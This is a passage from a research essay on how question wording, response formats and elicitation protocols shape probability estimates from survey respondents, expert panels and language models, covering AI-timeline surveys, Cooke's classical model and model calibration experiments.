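Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers who expect a war or a collapse could therefore give a later date for occupations without the two forecasts being inconsistent. But they would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption before 2051 serious enough to delay AI. The combined forecasts give a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every task by 2047 and a 20% chance that it will be able to do every occupation by 2051. If both milestones arrive together when there is no disruption, the chance of no disruption can be at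 most 0.20/0.50, or 40%.

The earlier questions differed too. People in the occupation group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Most often they named one in computer and mathematical work. The hardest cases were then fresh in their minds, and the theory that people construct beliefs from whatever comes to mind predicts that they would give a later date.

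Some respondents may also have taken "occupation" to include physical work that "task" did not. Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, although they were told to consider only what was feasible. A survey would have to vary the differences one at a time to measure how much each matters, for example by giving the instruction about disruption to half of each group.

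Adamczewski combines the task and occupation questions into a single estimate of a 50% chance by 2073. This stops people from picking whichever date they prefer, and Adamczewski found that the task date gets far more attention. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for instance, gives 2047 as a key finding and mentions framing effects under limitations. But if respondents took tasks and occupations to be different things, 2073 is not a forecast of either. It seems better to report both dates with the wording of both questions.

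Researchers can misreport the answer to even a well-designed question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first reported this as a plain probability and later corrected it. The two are different because, if every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid," the average would be 23% even though nobody thought it could be the most popular choice.

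### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

In 2022 the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the chances of various disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

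The institute also surveyed the public. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%. Another group first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X." The median estimate in that group was about 1 in 15 million.

The first answer, 5%, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. At 5%, extinction is 15,000 times as likely as the lightning death in the example, and at 1 in 15 million it is one-fiftieth as likely. By comparison, the largest gap between formats in Fischhoff and MacGregor's study of illnesses and accidents was a factor of about 220, for car accidents.

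The way of asking can change the answer greatly, but the survey can't show whether the examples or the response scale did so, because both changed together. Separating their effects would take four groups, with each scale used both with and without the examples, and the comparison covers only two of them. Commenters on the announcement disagreed about what the other two would show. One expected the examples to matter more than the odds. Another expected odds to have a large effect by themselves, because people hear odds mostly about lotteries and other long shots, and percentages about things like elections. The first commenter suggested testing the two explanations by showing one group tiny chances written as percentages and another group everyday chances written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

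An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's own forecasters, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a reply pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. If odds and examples lowered it by a factor of only 1,000, it would be about 1 in 260,000. Knowing a subject also doesn't always protect against the effect, as the forensic clinicians' estimates of violence showed.

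The employee also said in 2023 that there was very little research on how forecasters handle low probabilities, and that the institute had begun a project on it. Two years later, Grace still knew of only this one observation of the effect. It is therefore unknown whether experts or superforecasters would show it. The question is important for AI Impacts because its own surveys ask about extinction in percentages. In 2023, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5%, or 10% on one version of the question.

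Grace gives several reasons to think that respondents who answered 5% still meant roughly 5%. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant tiny numbers too. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI give similar or slightly higher figures than those who haven't, even though they have had more time to compare extinction with other unlikely events.

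The argument about whole numbers is the weakest of these, because it depends on people having a number in mind and rounding it. Slovic and Monahan's participants seemed to mark a position between "safe" and "dangerous," and someone who does that could easily write 5% to mean "unlikely." The last argument is better, though people who have thought a lot about AI risk have probably also heard other people's percentages. As Grace says, a lower number on an odds form would not necessarily be more accurate.

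### Stock prices and inflation

A stock market forecast can be given as a price or as a return. If an index stands at 5,000, a forecast of 5,500 is the same as a forecast of +10%. In *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts*, Markus Glaser and colleagues (2007) had about 250 students at two German universities forecast seven series of stock prices. Half the students forecast prices and half forecast returns. Those who forecast returns were more optimistic than those who forecast prices when a series had been rising, and more pessimistic when it had been falling. Students who forecast returns also gave narrower ranges. These differences were smaller among students who knew more about finance.

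Glaser and two colleagues later tested the effects of what people see and how they answer separately, which the extinction survey did not do. *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets* (2019) reports that forecasts were higher when people had to answer in returns instead of prices, but lower when the charts showed returns instead of prices. A survey that switched both at once could therefore find almost no difference, which could be mistaken for evidence that format doesn't matter. Experience did not reduce the effects in these studies, but people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were less affected.

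The placement of bins in an inflation survey can change the average forecast. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks Americans to divide 100% among ten bins, from inflation of 12% or more down to deflation of 12% or more. Half of the bins are for falling prices, so an equal split gives an average of zero. Someone who expects inflation of 6% but gives 30% weight to an equal split, as in the earlier example of partition dependence, would report an average of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.2%. If the bank moved every bin up by four percentage points, the same person would report about 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4%.

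Christoph Becker and colleagues (2023) randomly varied the bins in *Measuring Inflation Expectations* and found that people's reported expectations changed with the scale. This is a problem for a central bank when inflation rises, because bins designed for low inflation become too coarse, but replacing them would make it hard to tell whether a shift in answers came from the public's expectations or from the new bins. AI Impacts avoids that problem by keeping both of its formats, but as a result it never has a single clear date to report.

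### Living to 85 or dying by 85

The chance of living to a given age and the chance of dying by it should add up to 100%. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, John Payne and colleagues (2013) asked some people for their chance of living to an age and others for their chance of dying by it, in three studies with 2,300 respondents. The answers about living implied a life expectancy seven to nine years longer than the answers about dying.

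For a typical age, then, the two groups' answers add up to more than 100%. Neither support theory nor the noise model of Costello and Watts predicts this, since both imply that the probabilities given for an event and its opposite should add up to 100% on average. Payne and colleagues think people construct the belief when they are asked. A question about living brings to mind reasons to expect a long life, such as healthy grandparents, and a question about dying brings to mind reasons to expect a short one.

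Forecasts of how long someone will live can be checked within a few decades, unlike forecasts of AI or extinction. Participants in the Health and Retirement Study estimate their chance of living to certain ages, so researchers can later compare the answers with actual deaths. But the survey includes only the question about living to an age, not the one about dying by it, so it can't show which gives better forecasts. Payne and colleagues compared the two questions in experiments, but didn't check the answers against actual deaths.

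Payne and colleagues found that the wording also affected people's interest in life annuities, which pay an income until death and so are worth more to someone who expects to live longer.

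## Expert elicitation protocols and how they have been tested

For decisions about matters such as food safety or nuclear power, governments often question a small group of experts using an elicitation protocol, a fixed series of steps for turning what experts know into probabilities. This is more careful than a typical survey, in which nobody checks whether respondents have understood the question or thought of the relevant evidence. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) compares the three protocols that the European Food Safety Authority recommends: the Sheffield framework, Delphi and Cooke's classical model.

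### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, brings about four to eight experts together with a facilitator. Most of its steps guard against a particular fault:

1. The organizers collect the evidence in a dossier, and the experts add whatever is missing. Otherwise people rely too much on what comes to mind easily, such as recent findings or their own research.
2. The experts agree on an exact definition of the quantity, so that they all answer the same question.
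3. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside this range. If they would believe the report, they should widen the range. This counters overprecision.
4. Each expert then gives a median and quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts. The facilitator suggests no numbers, because they could act as anchors.
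5. The facilitator reveals the answers, and the experts explain their differences. The facilitator draws out quiet members and restrains forceful ones, so that the group doesn't simply follow the most senior or talkative person.
6. The group agrees on the probabilities that a rational, impartial observer of the discussion might hold. Experts can do this without giving up their own opinions, so there is less pressure to fake a consensus.

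The framework uses quartiles because people have trouble judging small probabilities. O'Hagan asked people on a training course for a time they were 95% confident a drive to the airport wouldn't exceed, or a time they were "almost sure" it wouldn't exceed. The average answer was about 90 minutes, whichever question came first. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people who give a "95%" range often just mean one that is very likely to be right.

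In 2014, O'Hagan led five experts in forecasting how the rate of long-term illness among people in the UK aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The group gave a 20% chance to a rise of more than 4%, although only one member had privately put the chance below 25%. O'Hagan questioned the figure and the experts defended it, but their reasons are not in the written record, so readers can't tell whether the discussion uncovered good evidence or just made the group overconfident.

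O'Hagan says SHELF needs an experienced facilitator, but according to the SHELF website, an untrained person who follows the documentation carefully should be able to do a competent job. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no study that had measured how much the facilitator matters. They cite only one test of SHELF's accuracy. It involved just three experts, and the group's answer was better than any of their initial ones.

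### Delphi and IDEA

Delphi limits the influence of forceful personalities by keeping the experts apart. They answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again, usually without meeting. The organizers combine the final answers with a formula, such as a simple average. Experts learn less from one another this way, and nobody is there to notice if they are confused. The first time the European Food Safety Authority used Delphi to elicit probabilities, it emailed the experts detailed instructions, but their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them.

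The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a form of Delphi that adds a discussion among the experts. They study the question and answer privately, discuss their reasons, and then answer privately again. The organizers combine the results. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but the experts don't have to agree.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to study cybercrime. Security experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with help from an AI model, given which of five hacking puzzles was the hardest it could solve. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to study it and answer, five minutes for discussion and two and a half minutes to revise. Murray and colleagues later discarded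 the answers of two experts who had misread the question, the kind of mistake that the discussion should catch. They had also told all the experts that the group's chance of success without AI was 25%, which may have anchored their estimates.

According to Hanea and colleagues, experts in IDEA studies tend to stick to their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change, and discussion usually improves the group's answer. But discussion also makes the experts' errors more alike, which leaves less for averaging to cancel. If n people's errors have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

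σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

If five experts' errors each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and are uncorrelated, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, it is 7.7 points, and adding more experts cannot bring it below 7.1. Discussion is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces each expert's error enough to make up for the lost independence. Because the experts first answer privately, researchers can check whether it did.

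### Cooke's calibration score

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Alongside the questions of interest, the experts answer seed questions, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible values into four bands that should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

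With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four bands. Suppose that an expert's actual counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so that her 90% ranges contain the truth only 12 times out of 20. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Cooke's method compares them with the expected shares by calculating

2 × 20 × [0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)] ≈ 12.4.

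This statistic is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is its p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With many questions, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives this expert a score of about 0.006. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) reports that 73% of the scores of 322 experts in real studies were below 0.05, a common cutoff for acceptable calibration.

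The score is unreliable when there are few seed questions. If the same expert had answered ten questions, with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, her score would have been 0.10, above the cutoff, even though her ranges missed just as often. The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83. Hanea and Nane describe an imaginary expert who achieves it, and another who gives the same ranges but whose median is exactly right on four of the questions. The second expert is better informed but scores only 0.39, because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the band below the median. They therefore advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05. But the weights depend on those scores, so if the two experts' ranges were equally informative, the first would get more than twice the weight of the second.

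Good seed questions are hard to find. Experts shouldn't already know the answers, or the questions test memory instead of judgment. The best seed questions ask for forecasts that researchers can soon check, such as a vaccination rate that an official report will publish next month. In a study of how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently reached, researchers had to use seed questions about other parasite-oyster pairs. Hanea and Nane also want seed questions to have the same format as the questions of interest. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities were related.

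### Information scores and weights

Calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so Cooke's method also measures how informative the ranges are. The information score compares an expert's answer with one that spreads probability evenly over all plausible values. If r is the share of the plausible values that lies in each band, the score is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄).

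Suppose the quantity is a percentage. An expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 has said only that it lies between 0 and 100, and the score is zero. Answers of 40, 50 and 60 divide the range into shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the score is about 1.15.

The method weights each expert in proportion to her calibration score multiplied by her average information score. Calibration affects the weights far more than information does, because calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of thousands. If the expert with a calibration score of 0.006 has an information score of 2, her product is 0.012. A colleague with a calibration score of 0.5 and an information score of 1 has a product of 0.5, and receives 98% of the weight. In the usual version, experts whose calibration scores fall below a cutoff receive no weight. The software chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the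 best score on the seed questions.

The method then averages the experts' probabilities, not the percentiles that mark the ends of their ranges. If one expert says 0 to 10 and another says 90 to 100, averaging the ends gives 45 to 55, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities preserves the disagreement. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaging percentiles with equal weights produced a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies.

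### The dispute over performance weights

Colson and Cooke used the same 33 studies to compare performance weights with equal weights. The true answers to the questions of interest rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested the combined forecast on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result like that would occur about one time in 1,000.

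But the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated. Their calibration score was about three-quarters of the score for equal weights, but they were twice as informative, so the product of the two scores was about 1.5 times as high. Their advantage therefore depends on combining the scores by multiplication. Someone who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth as often as they should has reason to prefer equal weights.

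Earlier tests were less favorable. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and predicted the answer to the missing one. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Using the same method, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

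Cooke replies that testing by leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so the combined forecast should be 50%. If we leave out one tail, the other nine tosses favor the first expert by four to one, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. Performance weighting scores worse than it should because removing an answer shifts weight away from the experts who predicted it well.

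The bias is real, and a weaker form of it would affect Colson and Cooke's test too, so they may have understated the advantage of performance weights. But Cooke invented the method, and the test uses the score that the method is designed to maximize. In an analysis of older studies, Eggstaff and colleagues used a more neutral measure and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from repeatedly splitting the same 62 studies, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. As O'Hagan points out, none of these tests shows that experts who do well on seed questions also do well on the questions of interest.

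### Training forecasters

Most protocols include some training, but Hanea and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously measured how much it helps in expert elicitation. Better evidence comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. The organizers randomly assigned forecasters to receive either an hour of online training in probability or none, according to the supplement to *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* by Moore, Swift and colleagues.

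One lesson concerned people who would answer 50% because they knew nothing about a topic. The example was whether the Saudi monarchy would survive until March 2013. The training suggested looking first at similar cases, and put the chance that an autocracy more than 50 years old would survive another year at about 90%. The forecaster could then adjust for the king's illness. If he had a 25% chance of dying, and the regime had a 20% chance of collapse if he died and 10% if he lived, the total chance of collapse was

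0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 12.5%.

Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that this kind of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years. That is a large improvement for one hour of training, but the training combined so much advice that we can't tell which parts worked. It also warned forecasters to be careful about moving from 90% to 99%, because they would gain much less if they were right than they would lose if they were wrong. This warning helps overconfident forecasters, but not someone whose credence really is 99%.

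### Asking the same person again

Averaging can also improve a single person's estimates. In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second guess. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one. Averaging helped about a tenth as much as a second person's opinion would have when people guessed again immediately, and about a third as much when they guessed again three weeks later.

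The delay probably helped because people had forgotten their first answer and drew on different memories. Averaging helps little when the two answers have similar errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it reduces the typical error by less than 3%. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) found a way to make the answers differ more without waiting. They asked people to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new one. Averaging then helped more than when people simply answered twice.

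Asking related questions can also help, because the answers should be coherent. If someone gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance, the two should add up to 100% but don't. The nearest coherent answers are 60% and 40%. If it rains, this correction reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If it stays dry, the sum falls from 0.74 to 0.72. Moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent ones always lowers this sum, although the gain may be small.

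Incoherence may also be a sign that someone knows little about the subject. Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked forecasters extra questions, adjusted their answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose original answers had been more coherent. This improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a simple average. The extra questions also help identify people who write 50% when they mean "I don't know." Their answers look coherent when the only options are rain and no rain, but if they give each of three teams a 50% chance of winning a tournament, the total is 150%.

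### Paying for accuracy

Under proper scoring rules, people earn little extra for reporting exactly the probability they believe. If payment falls linearly from $10 for a perfect Brier score to nothing for the worst possible score, someone who believes 70% but says 60% loses 10 cents on average. People who dislike risk also have a reason to move toward 50%, because an answer of 50% earns $7.50 whatever happens.

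Economists have tried to stop attitudes to risk from distorting reported beliefs by making the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested this rule in 2022 and found that people reported their beliefs less truthfully when given details of the incentives, with errors tending toward the middle of the scale. It may therefore work better to tell people that honesty is their best strategy than to show them those details.

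The forecasting tournament paid forecasters $250 for answering at least 30 questions, regardless of accuracy. The organizers also published a list of the 100 best Brier scores in each group, which gave people a reason to care about accuracy. But ranking can undermine a proper scoring rule, because someone who only wants to come first may do better by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe and hoping to be lucky.

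None of these rewards works for events that are decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose scoring skilled forecasters on how well they predict the median forecast of another skilled group. Forecasters would get feedback within days, but they would also score well by sharing the other group's mistakes. If a percentage scale led both groups to put the chance of extinction at 5%, their scores would not reveal the error.

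### What the remedies assume about the judge

Each remedy works only for a certain kind of judge.

| Remedy | What it assumes about the judge |
|---|---|
| Dossiers, discussion and training | Has relevant knowledge and can recall or use it when prompted |
| Averaging across people or repeated answers | Makes errors that are partly independent of those in the other answers |
| Performance weights | Doesn't know the answers to the seed questions, and judges other questions about as well |
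| Coherence adjustment and weighting | Answers related questions separately, without just making the numbers add up |
| Payment or ranking by score | Cares about the score and understands how to improve it |
| Short sessions with few questions | Has limited patience |

Experts have limited patience, so it is hard to use all the remedies at once. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop lasting a day or more, whereas a guide to IDEA suggests about 20 questions a day in total. Following both would leave room for only about five questions of interest in a one-day workshop. In the malware study, two of the experts left after the first hour of a two-hour workshop. Moving the questions online might save time without much loss of quality. *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?* (Cruickshank, 2018) compared interviews with an interactive online survey among students and found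 no significant differences where the two were directly comparable. Hanea and colleagues know of no study that has measured how much answers deteriorate as the number of questions grows.

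## Experiments that ask a language model for one probability in several ways

From 2022 to 2024, researchers broadly agreed that training a language model to follow instructions damages its calibration, but they disagreed about the best way to get a probability from it afterward. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that written confidence was better calibrated than the model's answer probabilities. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities were better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among samples did better than written confidence.

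Instruction training still worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after such training. On multiple-choice questions, the training raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points.

The disagreement about readouts may come partly from how researchers measured them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* keeps each answer, its written confidence and its grade fixed, and changes only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token probability was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too. A right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 57% of the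 time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. The figure for written confidence was 70%, so two teams could study the same answers from the same model and disagree about which readout better separates right answers from wrong ones. These averages come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the shift also appeared in models with up to 72 billion.

### Why the readouts differ

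A token probability covers only the words the researcher looks for. Suppose a model gives 45% to "yes," 15% to "Yes," 10% to "correct" and 30% to "no." Comparing only "yes" with "no" gives 0.45/0.75, or 60%, but counting all three ways of agreeing gives 70%. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) counted "yes" and "no" with or without capitals when they tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Even so, for 30% of the questions containing "either … or," the two words together received less than 80% of the probability.

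Models are also biased toward certain answer labels. If a model favors "no" whatever the question, the token probability of "yes" will be too low for both a claim and its opposite.

Written probabilities avoid these problems but cluster on a few values. When Li and colleagues collected 960 written probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, the model used only eight different values, and 70% of its answers were either 95% or 5%. A reader can't tell whether a written 95% means something closer to 90% or 99%. Written probabilities can also be far too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered only 16 to 29% of hard ten-option questions correctly. Their written confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. With one wording of the prompt, one of these models almost never wrote a readable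 number on three of the five tests.

### Answering before or after reasoning

The text a model writes before its answer can change the answer. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, had models predict what shoppers would do, such as whether they would use a coupon. They read off the probability of "yes" either immediately or after the model had written two to four sentences of reasoning. The immediate probabilities ranked shoppers more accurately in 12 of 13 comparisons. In the comparison with the largest difference, a shopper who used a voucher ranked above one who didn't 66% of the time without the reasoning and 52% of the time with it, when chance would give 50%.

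The reasoning often left out the best evidence. For one set of coupons, the most useful clue was how often the customer had used coupons before. One model's immediate predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with this clue, but after reasoning the correlation fell to 0.31, and only 17% of the explanations mentioned it. Many cited price sensitivity instead, regardless of the customer. This fits the idea that a judge constructs an answer from whatever considerations come up first.

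The loss was largest in models trained to write such explanations. A model without that training lost at most 4 points and in one case gained 2. GPT-5.5 doesn't release token probabilities, so Kraisingkorn and colleagues compared a number written before an explanation with one written after it, and found a difference of only 1.4 points. But GPT-5.5 reasons in hidden text before it writes anything, so even the number written first came after reasoning. The results also may not extend beyond shopping. Reasoning usually produces the answer to a mathematics problem, whereas a simple statistical model of past purchases predicts shoppers' behavior better than any of these language models did.

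A readout that ranks well can still be badly calibrated. One model gave "yes" an average token probability of 76% when only 20% of customers used the coupon. Its Brier score was 0.469, far worse than the 0.159 it would have got by always answering 20%. When Kraisingkorn and colleagues asked the same model to write a number from 0 to 100 before anything else, the average fell to 22% and the Brier score to 0.149, with almost no change in the ranking. Similarly, when people judged how deadly illnesses were, the response format greatly affected the size of their estimates but had much less effect on the order of the illnesses.

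### A rating, a label and a chance to pass

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether different written formats measure the same confidence. They gave five small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, 3,000 questions each about facts and mathematics. For every question, each model gave three responses:

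- a rating of its confidence from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a decision to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

Ghosh and colleagues preregistered the criterion that each pair of formats should have a rank correlation of at least 0.60 if the formats measured one stable confidence. The correlations were 0.13 between ratings and labels, −0.07 between ratings and decisions, and 0.25 between labels and decisions.

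The models' decisions also contradicted their confidence ratings. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 2/3. So a model that is 90% confident should always answer. But the models passed 27% of the time when they had rated their confidence at 90 or more.

The low correlations with the ratings are partly a ceiling effect, because 87% of the ratings were 90 or higher, which left little variation. For the same reason, the ratings aren't much use for deciding which answers to trust.

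Ghosh and colleagues also compared the labels, converted to probabilities, with agreement among ten sampled answers. They had 842 questions for this comparison, and the models got 28% of them right. Always stating 28% would earn a Brier score of 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.202. Any other set of probabilities earns approximately

0.202 + calibration error − resolution.

Resolution measures discrimination, so a higher figure is better.

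| Readout | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labels | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement discriminated twice as well as the labels, and this easily made up for its slightly worse calibration. The labels were well calibrated mainly because their probabilities stayed close to the overall success rate, like those of the forecaster who says 30% every day. Comparing the two on calibration alone would have favored the labels, even though agreement was the better readout overall. Agreement takes about ten times as much computation, because the model has to answer ten times.

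### Ten linked questions about one case

Li and colleagues tested the coherence of Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning turned off, and of Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev returns a probability instead of text.

Li and colleagues used 160 cases, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In 100 of them, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, the task was to decide what a set of medical research passages implied. For each label, the researchers asked in separate requests whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked a tenth question, which was which label applied.

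The probabilities that a label applies and that it doesn't should add up to 100%. The table covers all 480 such pairs.

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 100% | 6.4 points | 29.3 points | 12.2 points |
| Average total | 105% | 74% | 105% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

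Qwen's first-token readout leans heavily toward "no." When the label was "entailment," meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, the average probability was 11% that the label applied and 42% that it did not. Qwen's written numbers lean slightly toward "yes." Much of the incoherence therefore comes from the readout, and neither total can be taken as Qwen's actual credence. The totals of Qwen's written numbers missed 100% by more than 10 points in 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev, but Qwen's misses were much larger.

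Random variation explains little of Jev's incoherence. When Li and colleagues repeated a request, the answer changed by about 1 point on average, and noise of that size would produce an average miss of only 1.3 points.

Jev's totals roughly fit support theory. They were close to 100% for a label and its negation, but for three labels judged separately they averaged 114% and exceeded 100% in 159 of 160 cases. Qwen's first-token totals for three labels averaged 71%, the opposite of the human pattern. Jev's probability for "B or C" was 5 points lower than for "not A," and Qwen's first-token probability was 6 points lower. Support theory predicts a higher probability for "B or C," because naming the possibilities should make them seem more likely.

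A pull toward 50%, as in the model of Costello and Watts, fits Jev better. Since exactly one of three labels applies, the average probability should be 33.3% for "A" and 66.7% for both "not A" and "B or C." Jev's averages were 38.0% for "A," 67.4% for "not A" and 62.4% for "B or C." With an error rate d of 14%, the formula P + d − 2dP gives 38.0% for "A" and 62.0% for the other two. These values are within half a point of Jev's averages for "A" and "B or C" but about 5 points too low for "not A," so the word "not" seems to have an effect of its own. Jev's answers are too repeatable for random error to be the cause, but a consistent correction for thin evidence, as in the Bayesian sampler model, could produce the same pull.

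Jev's two formats, one asking which label applies and the other asking yes or no about each label, gave probabilities for the same label that differed by 9 points on average. Probabilities in the first format always total 100%, but scaling the yes-or-no answers to total 100% didn't bring the two formats closer. A company that picks a cutoff for action in one format therefore can't assume it will work in the other.

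Li and colleagues used only one wording of each question, and they cite an earlier audit in which negating a question changed Jev's answers no more than paraphrasing it did. Some of the incoherence may therefore be general sensitivity to wording. A model could also pass every coherence test without knowing anything, by always giving 1/3 to a label and 2/3 to its negation.

### Words for probability

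In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain," and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible," which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. So if a model writes that a side effect is "unlikely," a patient will probably imagine a smaller risk than the model would have given as a number. The human studies are decades old, though, so some of the gap could reflect changes in how people use the words.

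Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a new request, turn the word back into a number. Some error is unavoidable, because there are fewer common expressions than numbers. GPT-5.5's final number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. The four weakest models were off by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Within one family, smaller models made larger errors, with averages of 4.6 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano.

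Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent from one attempt to the next, but it increased the differences between models. It also led some smaller models to make mistakes. In one explanation of "impossible," GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and answered 90%.

### The model's own answer and the other items in the prompt

A model's probability for an answer can also depend on who seems to have given that answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and measured their confidence in it. Confidence was higher for the "own" answer by 16 points when measured by the token probability of "true," 18 points when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points when it gave a verbal label. The difference wasn't reliably smaller in larger models. With percentages, it was under 2 points for the 70-billion-parameter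 Llama 3.1, but 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 20 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

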